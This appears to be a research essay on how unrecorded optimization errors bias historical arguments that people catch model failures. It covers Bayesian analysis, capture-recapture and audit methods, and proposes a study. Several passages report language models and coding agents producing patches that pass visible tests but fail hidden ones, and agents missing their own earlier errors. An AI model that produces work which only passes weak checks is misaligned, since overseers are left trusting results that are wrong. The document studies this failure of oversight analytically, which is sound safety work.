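Consider two imaginary worlds. All the numbers are illustrations, since nobody has measured the real ones.

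| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous errors | 147 | 100 |
| Plausible-looking errors | 0 | 900 |
| Conspicuous errors caught (95%) | 140 | 95 |
| Plausible-looking errors caught (5%) | 0 | 45 |
| Total caught | 140 | 140 |
| Share caught | 95% | 14% |
| Errors missed | 7 | 860 |

Suppose people catch 140 errors in each of two worlds and record them all, but miss seven in one world and 860 in the other. A historian who counted the recorded errors could not tell which world they came from.

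The mix of errors is a better guide than the total. All the recorded errors in the first world are conspicuous, but in the second 45 of the 140, or 32%, are plausible-looking. In general,

recorded plausible-looking errors ÷ recorded conspicuous errors = (1 − q)/q × d₀/d₁.

In the second world, plausible-looking errors outnumber conspicuous ones nine to one, but the record contains only 9 × 1/19, or 0.47, plausible-looking errors for each conspicuous one. Even a modest number of plausible-looking errors in the record should therefore make a reader suspect that there are many more.

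The clue gets weaker as detection gets worse. If people caught only one plausible-looking error in a thousand, the 900 in the second world would add about one case to the record, and the mix would look almost the same as in the first world. People's preference for recording amusing errors would hide the rest further. Published collections also don't classify errors this way. The 15 mismatches between model and problem that Dutch analysts reported to Tilanus could have been either kind.

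Dividing errors into two kinds is also a simplification, because reviewers disagree. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which five professional developers judged each of 189 patches. All five agreed on only 118. An error that is glaring to one reviewer may look fine to another, so the probability of detection varies by degrees and depends on who the reviewers are and how many there are. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), one AI agent found 589 faulty programs among 20,375 that had passed their official tests. Five agents together found 906, so the first had caught at most 65% of them.

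### How much a clean record should reassure

A clean record is one with no exploited error that did serious harm. By Bayes' rule, such a record should raise someone's confidence that people manage these errors well only to the extent that it is more likely if they do than if they don't.

Suppose that someone begins with even odds. If people manage the errors, the chance of a clean record is 0.95, which allows for an occasional disaster. If they don't, the chance is u. After seeing a clean record, the person's confidence that people manage the errors should be

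0.95 ÷ (0.95 + u).

If unmanaged errors would leave the record clean only one time in ten, a clean record raises confidence that errors are manageable from 50% to 90%. If they would leave it clean eight times in ten, a clean record raises that confidence only to 54%. These figures are also illustrative, but they show how much the strength of the evidence depends on the chance that unmanaged errors would be detected.

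The value of u depends on how likely each serious error is to reach the record. If poor management would have produced 45 serious errors, each with an independent 5% chance of reaching the record, all 45 would stay hidden with probability 0.95⁴⁵, or about 0.1. If the chance were 0.5%, that probability would be about 0.8. The first result should encourage sceptics, because the record would probably contain at least one serious error even if people missed 19 out of 20.

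A clean record is encouraging only if the errors come to light independently. If a single kind of check would reveal all 45 errors, and there is a 5% chance that anyone runs it, the record stays clean 95% of the time. A clean record then provides no evidence, and the observer's confidence stays at 50%. For example, no hospital's plan could fail the Houston laboratory's head and neck audit before 2001, because the audit had not yet begun.

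*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) shows, on the small scale of one software project, how missing checks can be mistaken for good results. One audit stopped running without producing a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, which left out checks that never ran.

Weak detection makes a clean record less informative, but such a record doesn't lower confidence in any of these examples. Someone who was already 80% confident on other grounds would end at 97% in the favourable case and 83% in the unfavourable one. Critics therefore can't treat the absence of known disasters as evidence of hidden ones.

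### Rejecting answers until one passes

Dantzig went through four menus, rejecting or correcting each absurdity as it appeared. Sceptics argue that people cope with exploited errors by iterating like this, and iterating does remove the mistakes that a reviewer can see.

Suppose that 60% of a system's answers are right, 30% are visibly wrong, and 10% are wrong but look right. A reviewer rejects every visibly wrong answer and asks for another. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then

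10 ÷ (60 + 10) = 14%.

The review is worthwhile because it raises the share of right answers from 60% to 86%. But hidden errors also rise, from 10% to 14%, because some of the answers that replace rejected ones are wrong in less obvious ways. Further rounds don't reduce the 14%, since the reviewer can't recognise those errors. By the end every remaining error is hidden, and the only errors the reviewer knows about are the ones already caught.

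Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same ceiling when language models write programs repeatedly until one passes a set of tests. They generated at least 200 programs for each of a set of short programming exercises, using the exercises' original tests as the reviewer and a much more thorough set of tests as a proxy for correctness. Weaker models were more likely to produce programs that passed the original tests but failed the more thorough ones.

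The share of wrong programs among those accepted also grew with the number of attempts. Models solved the easy problems within a few tries, so the problems that took many tries were mostly hard ones, where an accepted program was more likely to be wrong. A long run of rejected answers is therefore a reason to distrust the one that is eventually accepted.

A solver returns the highest-scoring plan, and if someone forbids that plan, it returns the next best under the same faulty model. Suppose the workshop's typist has entered 0.02 hours for a bench and the solver returns a plan for 6,000 benches. The foreman objects, so the office limits benches to 20 a week without looking for the cause. The solver now returns a plan for 20 benches and just under 40 tables, with a predicted profit of $3,092. This plan looks reasonable, so the limit has made the error harder to notice. The benches actually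 take 40 hours. If the carpenters make them first, they have time for fewer than 27 tables, and the workshop earns $2,300 instead of the $2,400 it would have earned from tables alone.

A similar thing happened in an experiment with real software bugs. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), a language model attempted 449 repairs, and other software wrote tests for them. At first, 229 patches passed those tests, but 50 of them (21.8%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. The researchers then showed the model the test results for the other 220 and let it revise them. Another 22 patches passed, but 14 of those failed the hidden tests, raising the faulty share of accepted patches to 25.5%. A second model's share rose from 33.0% to 35.9%. Wu and colleagues caution that this result concerns one method of revision and doesn't show that tests always make repairs worse.

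Older repair programs, which searched through lists of possible code changes, had the same difficulty. Long and Rinard studied two of them in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016). Among the changes a program could try for a given bug, there was typically at most one correct patch and far more wrong patches that passed the tests. Letting the programs try a larger range of changes could add the correct patch to the search, but it also made them more likely to stop at a wrong one first. Good rules for deciding which patches to try first helped considerably. Such rules contain information about what a correct patch looks like, which a pass or fail result doesn't provide.

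### Whether serious errors give themselves away

Sceptics can accept all this and still argue that the hidden errors are mild. A solver that finds a large mistake tends to exploit it heavily, so the worst plans are also the strangest. The workshop's order for 6,000 benches would have been ruinous, but nobody would have placed it. On this view, people are most likely to catch the most harmful errors, so a low average detection rate overstates the danger.

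This is probably partly true, but a plan can match a reviewer's expectations and still do harm because the model is wrong about the world. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed a truss to be as stiff as possible under the one load in their model. Under the worst combination of that load and stray loads up to a tenth as large, it could yield more than 3,360 times as far as under the modelled load alone. An experienced engineer might notice the missing bracing, but the solver's score does not reflect this weakness, which would be catastrophic in a real structure.

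Mild errors can also cost more in total because they last longer. Suppose that a company's weekly profit varies with a standard deviation of s, and that an error costs L a week. The average over n weeks has a standard error of s/√n. If managers notice a loss once it reaches twice that, they need

n = 4s²/L² weeks,

and by then the company has lost L × n, or 4s²/L. The smaller the weekly loss, the larger the total. With a standard deviation of $300, an error that costs $300 a week comes to light after four weeks and $1,200. An error that costs $30 a week takes 400 weeks, nearly eight years, and the total is $12,000. Even this assumes that the managers know what the profit should have been.

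A radiotherapy case from England, though it involved no optimizer, tests the reply that very large harm attracts investigators however sensible the plan looked. *Computer Error Blamed for Cancer Deaths* (Roanoke Times, 1993) reports that between 1982 and 1991 a hospital in Stoke-on-Trent gave 1,045 cancer patients up to 35% less radiation than their doctors had prescribed. An inquiry concluded that the error may have contributed to dozens of deaths.

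The cause was an unnecessary correction. The Independent reported that the planning computer already allowed for the distance between the radiation source and the patient's skin. A member of staff who didn't know this added her own allowance, and she discovered the mistake herself in December 1991.

Underdosing is hard to see in individual patients. If a tumour grows back, the doctor may reasonably think it resisted the treatment, as some tumours do at the correct dose. Specialists had some warning in 1988, when more than 200 patients in Exeter received doses 25% too high. *Radiation dose error undetected for 10 years* (1992), an article in the *British Medical Journal*, recalls that many radiotherapists then wondered whether some hospital might be giving too little. The Stoke error still continued for about three more years.

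The Stoke case also partly supports the sceptics, because the error was eventually recorded and led to an inquiry. Harm on that scale may well be too large to stay hidden for ever. But for almost a decade, anyone who judged the hospital by its known accidents would have thought it safe.

### Hidden losses and visible gains

Sceptics might instead concede that hidden errors are common and say that the gains from optimization far exceed them. A simple threshold shows when this reply succeeds. Let w be the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and suppose that each wrong answer costs c times as much as a right answer gains. Using the system pays as long as

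c < (1 − w)/w.

When the reviewer above accepts a wrong answer one time in seven, the company comes out ahead as long as a typical mistake costs less than six times what a typical success brings in. If the two amounts are about equal, the company is far better off with the system than without it, even though no one will ever find most of the mistakes.

For ordinary commercial planning, where an error usually wastes a few per cent, this reply is probably right, even if the detection rate is low. But it depends on the value of c. In the experiments by Stroebl and colleagues, when a wrong program lost four times what a right one gained, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models, even if computing were free. When the loss was large enough, the best number was zero. They say c could be much greater than one in security-sensitive software, where a subtle bug may let an attacker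 in, but they don't estimate it for any real use. An average can also mislead when a few mistakes account for most of the losses. A planner might make money for 20 years and then lose all of it on a plan that failed under conditions the model had left out.

### What the argument about AI needs

Grue_Slinky's historical argument combines two claims: people quickly notice where a method fails, and finding out rarely causes large-scale harm. The record of operations research supports the second claim better than the first. Decades of use without a known catastrophe put some limit on the total damage. They are much weaker evidence of the share of errors that people caught, because either low stakes or good detection could have kept the damage low.

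Suppose each of the seven missed errors in the first imaginary world costs $1.23 million, and each of the 860 missed errors in the second costs $10,000. The hidden loss is about $8.6 million in both worlds, and their histories are equally reassuring. Now suppose both worlds adopt a more powerful technology, with the same number of errors and the same detection rates, but every missed error costs $10 million. The first world loses $70 million and the second loses $8.6 billion.

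If AI systems will have more power to do damage than solvers have had, the argument about AI therefore depends mainly on the detection rate. Sceptics could rely on limited harm instead, but they would then have to show that mistakes by AI will continue to do about as little harm as mistakes in production plans. They can't show this from operations research, because its solvers mostly made recommendations within one company or hospital, where the harm they could do was limited whether or not anyone noticed their errors.

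A better answer for the sceptics is that people check more carefully when the stakes are higher. Nobody audits a workshop's benches the way a laboratory audits radiotherapy, or needs to. If so, we can't infer from low detection rates in low-stakes fields how carefully people would check powerful AI. The evidence from radiotherapy is mixed. The danger did lead people to set up an outside audit with physical measurements, but all 31 failures that Glenn and colleagues studied had passed the hospitals' own checks.

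More checking also brings more false alarms. In one study that Wu and colleagues describe, automatically generated tests flagged 16 of 257 patches that people had labelled correct. Ten of the 16 were wrong, but the other six were correct. Someone had to examine all 16 to tell which, and that work grows with the number of results under review.

Detection also seems to be harder than repair, at least for AI agents that check their own work. *FeatureArc* (2026) tests agents that add features to a program in stages, where a mistake at one stage can carry over into the next. After a failed stage, the agents missed the earlier error 94.9% of the time. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. Even when an agent's own tests all passed after a failed stage, its new work passed the hidden tests only 24.5% of the time. Human reviewers may do better, but companies that leave checking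 to the agents will get rates closer to these.

Most technical fields advance by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and improving it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI alignment writer John Wentworth expects this to work for AI "so long as we can see the problems", and concludes that people who want to reduce the risk should focus on situations where the process fails. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a later response, considers a more hopeful route, in which people start with a fairly powerful AI that behaves well in familiar conditions and improve it step by step until it fully accepts correction. Even its author thinks that trying to build a superintelligence of that kind would be reckless and would probably fail.

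For either approach, the timing of detection matters as well as the rate. An airline that discovers a faulty booking rule after 29 years can still change it. At Stoke, patients had already died by the time of the discovery, and a slow discovery would also come too late if an AI system's first serious error couldn't be undone.

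## Evidence that could correct for the missing cases

Tax authorities, software inspectors and researchers on corporate fraud also see only the cases that somebody caught, and they have several ways to estimate the ones everyone missed. Hardly anyone seems to have applied these methods to optimized plans in use, apart from the phantom audits in radiotherapy.

### Random samples of accepted plans

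Instead of relying on suspicion, an investigator can list every plan a company accepted in a year, draw a random sample and check each sampled plan equally thoroughly. If 12 of 200 sampled plans contain an exploited error, the estimated share is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 10%. If none do, the true share is probably below 1.5%, because with a higher share, a sample of 200 would contain no exploited errors less than 5% of the time.

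A sample of 200 plans is of little use for finding rare, ruinous errors. If one plan in 1,000 contains such an error, there is an 82% chance that the sample includes none of them. An investigator who worries most about ruinous errors should sample more heavily from the plans with the most at stake.

The estimate also assumes that the check reveals an error whenever there is one. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of taxpayers for research. These audits are well designed to detect common evasion such as unreported self-employment income, according to Deloitte's *IRS random audits underestimate noncompliance among high-income taxpayers, new report says* (2021). But *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* found that, although the sample included wealthy evaders, the audits between 2006 and 2013 missed most of the sophisticated evasion that ran through offshore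 intermediaries and certain private businesses.

The choice of check matters just as much for optimized plans. Altering the data slightly, as in the NETLIB retest, takes little effort and requires only the model, but it covers only errors in the altered numbers. It could not have uncovered the missing salt limit in Dantzig's diet, because the model had no salt limit to alter. Measuring the result in the real world can also reveal omissions, if they affect what is measured. If a check finds only 60% of the errors present, the 6% in the example becomes 10%, so an investigator also needs to know what share of errors the check finds.

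### Planted errors and an accidental trial

One way to find out is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers find. Suppose an analyst puts 20 errors into copies of a company's models, and reviewers who don't know which errors are planted find five of them. They also find eight real ones. If real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, the reviewers caught a quarter of both:

real errors in total = 8 ÷ (5/20) = 32.

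That leaves 24 real errors undiscovered. With so few planted errors, the estimate is rough. The detection probability could be anywhere from 9% to 49%, which puts the total between 16 and 92.

The weak point is the assumption that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, since analysts can plant only errors they can think of. Copying mistakes from old cases, such as an outdated price or a missing constraint, would help. In operations research, the analyst should also plant the errors before the solver runs. Many will leave the plan unchanged, as the overstated labour for a bench did, and the analyst should count only those the solver exploits. If some of these produce absurd plans and others ordinary-looking ones, the analyst can use the trial to estimate separate detection probabilities for conspicuous and plausible-looking errors.

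A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced errors into a live system for deciding which children need protection, something nobody could ethically have done on purpose. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a computer tool showed them a risk score between 1 and 20, calculated from official records. The tool was later found to have been miscalculating some inputs, partly because database queries wrongly returned zeros. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and what they had done.

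This tool predicted risk and didn't optimize anything, so no solver exploited the fault. But experienced staff did partly resist the wrong figures. The tool recommended an investigation for the cases it rated highest-risk, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to refuse. They investigated 66% of all cases with this recommendation and 57% of the cases where the tool made it by mistake.

Staff did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were often right, since the county offered services after an investigation in more than half of the cases with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others.

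Sceptics can fairly cite this as evidence that people don't follow a computer blindly. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the result partly to circumstances that many users of optimization lack. The staff had heard the call, could look up the correct records, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A foreman with a production plan for 80 benches has no separate record of how long a bench takes to make.

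Staff can also resist a wrong score without finding the fault behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the values it used. They add that such faults are not uncommon, but that organizations are seldom open about them. This lack of openness creates visibility bias at the stage of publication.

### Two independent reviews

Two reviewers who work separately can produce an estimate without planted errors. Suppose one finds 40 errors in a set of models, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 40, or 30%. If that reviewer also found 30% of all the errors, the total is

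40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100.

Together they found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different errors, so 42 remain. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting the marked ones in the next catch. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, researchers brought the method to software inspection in 1992.

The estimate is too low when the same errors are easy for both reviewers to find. Suppose a set of models contains 40 obvious errors, of which each reviewer finds 90%, and 160 plausible-looking ones, of which each finds 5%. On average, each reviewer finds 36 + 8 = 44 errors, and both find the same 32.4 obvious errors and 0.4 plausible-looking ones, or 32.8 in all. The formula gives 44 × 44 ÷ 32.8, or about 59 errors. Since the reviewers have found about 55 different errors, they would conclude that about four remain, when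 about 145 do.

If both reviewers have the same chance of finding any given error, the size of this bias follows from how much that chance varies between errors:

true total = estimate × (1 + v²),

where v is the standard deviation of the chance divided by its average. In the example v² is 2.4, so the true total is 3.4 times the estimate. Calculating the two kinds separately would fix this in theory, but two reviewers would often have no plausible-looking error in common, and the formula would then divide by zero.

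In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam note that capture-recapture estimates of the number of defects are too low because inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions. They propose a correction based on past experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the method substantially underestimated the number of defects.

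The estimate can also be too high, as when one analyst checks the data and the other checks the constraints, so they find few of the same errors. When both do the same job, the true figure is probably higher than the estimate. A large estimate is then still good evidence that there are many errors, but a small one shouldn't reassure anybody.

### Events that suddenly improve detection

Sometimes an outside event forces people to look much harder at one group of cases. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used one such event, the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. After the scandal at its client Enron in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors. Those auditors had strong reason to search the old accounts, and journalists and investors betting on a fall in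 share prices were looking for similar frauds.

The researchers counted misconduct that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, at 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies. They made two assumptions: that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all the misconduct at those clients. The detection probability in ordinary times is then

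share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught.

If 3% of the other companies and 9% of the former clients were caught, for example, ordinary scrutiny would find one case in three. The actual ratio was 0.29 for fraud that auditors uncovered and 0.34 for corrections to published accounts that went beyond clerical errors. Dyck and colleagues combine these two measures into a best estimate of 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. Two broader measures gave 0.47 and 0.52. Dyck and colleagues use "fraud" loosely, because companies settle most such allegations without a verdict.

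Either assumption could be wrong, but the researchers tested the first. Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies on eight measures of misconduct between 1998 and 2000, and the two groups did not differ significantly in 2004–2006, after the special attention had faded. The true detection probability is lower than the estimate if the second assumption fails and some fraud stayed hidden at the former clients, or if the Enron scandal also led people to examine other companies more closely.

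A comparable event in operations research might be the closure of a company that sells planning software. Its customers would have to rebuild their models in other software, and a new team would check every coefficient. Researchers could then compare the old errors found at these customers with those found at other suppliers' customers over the same period. This would work only if the closure were unrelated to the quality of the models and somebody recorded the errors. The figure of one third wouldn't carry over to production plans. Fraud is harder to find in one respect, because fraudsters hide what they do and nobody hides a wrong coefficient. But investors can make money by exposing a fraud, and they have nothing to gain from exposing a bad production plan.

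Detection-controlled estimation relies on differences between examiners instead of a sudden event. Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, applied it to American tax audits from 1982 and 1985. One equation describes how much a taxpayer evades, depending on income, occupation and similar facts. Another describes the fraction that the examiner finds, which depends partly on who the examiner is. A return on which the examiner found nothing can come about in two ways:

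P(nothing found) = P(no evasion) + P(evasion) × P(examiner misses it).

Feinstein chose the values that made all the audit results together most likely. These values imply that the average examiner found about half of the evasion, so each dollar the audits uncovered corresponded to a total of $1.94 in 1982 and $1.96 in 1985.

Comparing examiners who review similar cases can show which ones detect more, but it is harder to tell from the comparison what they all miss. Suppose three reviewers each receive 100 similar models and find errors in 20, 12 and 4 of them. The second reviewer appears to be 60% as good as the first. But the counts fit both an error rate of 20%, if the first reviewer catches every faulty model, and a rate of 40%, if the first catches only half. Feinstein estimates the absolute rates by making assumptions about how evasion and detection vary, and therefore warns readers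 to treat those rates with caution.

The IRS still makes an adjustment of this kind. According to GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the adjustment raises the estimate of tax that individuals fail to report from $145 billion to $278 billion. This factor of 1.92 is close to Feinstein's, but it isn't independent confirmation because the methods are related. GAO criticized the IRS for never analysing why its examiners miss so much, and in July 2025 the IRS reported that it was developing a new method with an outside group. In operations research, a consulting firm that reviews many clients' models could produce the data for a similar adjustment by assigning the models to its reviewers at random.

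### Forecasts on file

These methods are unnecessary if somebody records what each plan is expected to achieve before the outcome is known, then compares that forecast with what happened. The records must cover every project, not just the ones people remember.

Norway's petroleum regulator has such a file. When a company decides to develop an oil field, it has to submit a production forecast with a low, a middle and a high figure. Only one outcome in ten should fall below the low figure and one in ten above the high one. Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues (2020), in *Production Forecasting*, obtained the confidential forecasts for fields approved between 1995 and 2017 and compared them with actual production over the first four years. For 32 fields the data were complete enough to test the ranges:

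| Actual production | Share expected from sound forecasts | Share of the 32 fields |
|---|---|---|
| Below the low figure | 10% | 59% |
| Below the middle figure | 50% | 84% |
| Between the low and high figures | 80% | 31% |

Bad luck is a poor explanation, because if each field had an even chance of falling short of its forecast, 27 or more of the 32 would do so only about once in 18,000 trials. That calculation assumes the fields are independent, and they aren't fully, since they share an oil price and a drilling industry. The forecasts improved for a while, but by the end of the 22 years they were as bad as at the start, even though companies had adopted much more sophisticated methods for handling uncertainty. The regulator collected the figures throughout, and Bratvold and colleagues describe theirs as the first public study of how good such forecasts are.

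Inflated oil-field forecasts have been attributed to optimism and to deliberate overstatement by people who wanted their projects approved, not to a solver. One clue is that forecasts were more inflated after periods of low oil prices, when projects needed better numbers to win approval. The optimizer's curse would also cause some disappointment, since companies develop the fields that look most promising, and comparing forecasts with results can't separate these causes. The comparison is evidence against the idea that professionals soon correct a persistent error, but it doesn't show how often solvers exploit one.

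Investment portfolios provide a closer test because an optimizer chooses them. The standard method estimates each asset's average return and how the assets move together, then looks for the mix with the best balance of return and risk. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared 14 such models with putting the same amount into every asset, and found that none was consistently better across seven datasets.

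A 2006 draft of the paper, *1/N*, explains why with two assets that are really identical. Each returns 8% a year on average with a volatility (the standard deviation of the yearly return) of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. The sensible choice is half in each. Now suppose an analyst estimates the first asset's return at 9%. With equal volatilities, the optimizer sets the two holdings in proportion to

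9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91.

Scaled to add up to 100%, these weights are 635% in the first asset and −535% in the second, which means borrowing the second asset and selling it to buy more of the first. The model predicts a return of 14.4%. Both assets actually return 8%, so the portfolio also returns 8%, but with a volatility of 26% instead of 20%.

An error of one percentage point has produced a conspicuous result. If the investor forbids negative holdings, the optimizer puts everything into the first asset. This portfolio looks ordinary, and it does almost no harm because the assets are nearly the same. A crude limit like the one Dantzig put on bouillon cubes works well in this example, but with real data such limits helped only modestly in the standard model.

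The Sharpe ratio measures performance as the average return above a risk-free investment, divided by the volatility. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the tests with data up to 2023 and deducted trading costs. In the table, "with hindsight" means that the optimizer saw the very returns on which the portfolio was judged, and "achieved" means that it saw only the previous ten years:

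| Data | Study | With hindsight | Achieved | Equal amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of the US stock market | DeMiguel and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Sectors of the US stock market | Gelmini and Uberti | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 24 portfolios grouped by company traits and market factors | DeMiguel and colleagues | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| 24 portfolios grouped by company traits and market factors | Gelmini and Uberti | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

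In every row, the optimizer achieved less than it appeared to offer in hindsight. But in the last row, it still did far better than investing equal amounts. Gelmini and Uberti also found more strategies that beat this simple rule than the original study had, though none did so consistently.

This comparison is possible because share prices are public, so anyone can calculate what a portfolio that nobody bought would have earned. A factory can keep its forecasts as easily as an oil company can, and it should, but it can't look up what a rejected production plan would have yielded.

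### Groups run without the optimizer

To learn how a simple planning rule would perform in place of its optimizer, a company has to use the rule somewhere. It can choose some depots, routes or weeks at random as a holdout group, plan them by the rule and compare the results with those from the optimizer. Random choice matters because managers would otherwise keep the optimizer for the cases where they expect it to do well.

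Holdout groups are most valuable when a plan shapes the data used to judge it, as in the spiral-down effect. An airline could reserve every seat on a few trial flights for full-fare passengers and count how many book. But travellers who find no cheap seat may take one on the next departure, which would distort the results for that flight too, so it would be safer to run the trial on whole routes.

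Small losses require large trials. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, each group needs roughly

16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

observations. If a depot's weekly costs vary with a standard deviation of 10%, detecting a difference of 2% takes 400 depot-weeks in each group. For a difference of 0.3% it takes nearly 18,000.

Many companies will only compare results before and after they introduce the software. In Allegheny County, the share of the highest-risk cases that staff investigated rose from 58% to 71% after the county introduced its tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the rise to the tool because neither county policy nor the types of calls seemed to change at the time, but a delivery company can rarely say that nothing else relevant changed.

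Comparison with a holdout group can also fail to reveal an exploited error, because an optimizer with a faulty model may still easily outperform the simple rule. To find the error, the trial has to vary a condition that the model assumes, as the airline's trial flights do.

### A study for operations research

One study could combine these methods. Suppose 20 companies and public agencies agree to save every run of their planning software for a year, including the model, the data, the plan and the reason for any rejection by staff. The saved runs include both the errors staff caught and the plans they accepted. Say the year produces 4,000 accepted plans and 60 exploited errors that staff noticed and traced. The researchers draw 400 of the accepted plans at random.

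Managers from other companies judge whether each plan looks odd before anyone knows whether it contains an error. Another team then remeasures the figures the plan depends on most, especially those in the binding constraints, and asks the people who carry out the plan what the model leaves out. The team also measures a similar number of figures for activities the solver rejected. If solvers exploit errors, the errors in these figures should favor the chosen activities more than the rejected ones.

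The team corrects the model, runs the solver again and compares the old plan with the new one. The corrected model will still contain mistakes, and the solver will select the new plan partly because of them, so the comparison has to use measurements that were not given to the solver. An error counts as missed if it made the old plan at least 1% worse than the new one and nobody at the company had traced it.

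Planted errors show how thorough the team is. If it finds 30 of 40, its detection probability is 75%. Since the sample is a tenth of all the plans, each missed error it finds stands for 10 ÷ 0.75, or about 13, in the full set. The possible results look like this:

| Missed errors found in the sample | Estimated missed errors in all 4,000 plans | Share of errors that staff caught | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
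| 0 | 0 | 100% | at least 60% |
| 1 | 13 | 82% | 45–98% |
| 12 | 160 | 27% | 18–42% |
| 40 | 533 | 10% | 8–13% |

The ranges would be somewhat wider if they included the uncertainty in the 75%. The researchers should repeat the calculation for plausible-looking errors alone, using the managers' judgements, because a high overall rate could come entirely from absurd plans that anybody would have rejected.

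The sample would give the sceptics real support if it contained no more than one or two missed errors, if staff had caught most of the plausible-looking errors, and if the missed errors did no more harm than the caught ones would have done. These results would be direct evidence for premise 3, that unrecorded cases resemble recorded ones. But even a sample of 400 with no missed errors would show only that staff catch at least about 60% of errors. Showing that they catch at least 90% would take a sample of about 1,900, again with none missed.

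If the team found a dozen missed errors that each cost 1% or 2%, sceptics could no longer say that people notice the errors, which is the part of their argument that matters for more powerful systems. They could still say that optimization is worth having and that its hidden losses are bearable. If the missed errors cost more than the caught ones, that would count against even the weaker claim that the missing cases are no worse than the known ones. Neither large savings compared with a rule of thumb nor a year without complaints would help the sceptics on this point, because both are compatible with every row of the table.

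Recruiting companies may be the hardest part. Volunteers probably check their models more carefully than companies that refuse, so a low detection rate among volunteers would be strong evidence against the sceptics, while a high rate would be weaker evidence in the sceptics' favour. Norway's regulator reduced this problem by requiring every operator to file a forecast and letting researchers publish the results without naming the companies or fields.
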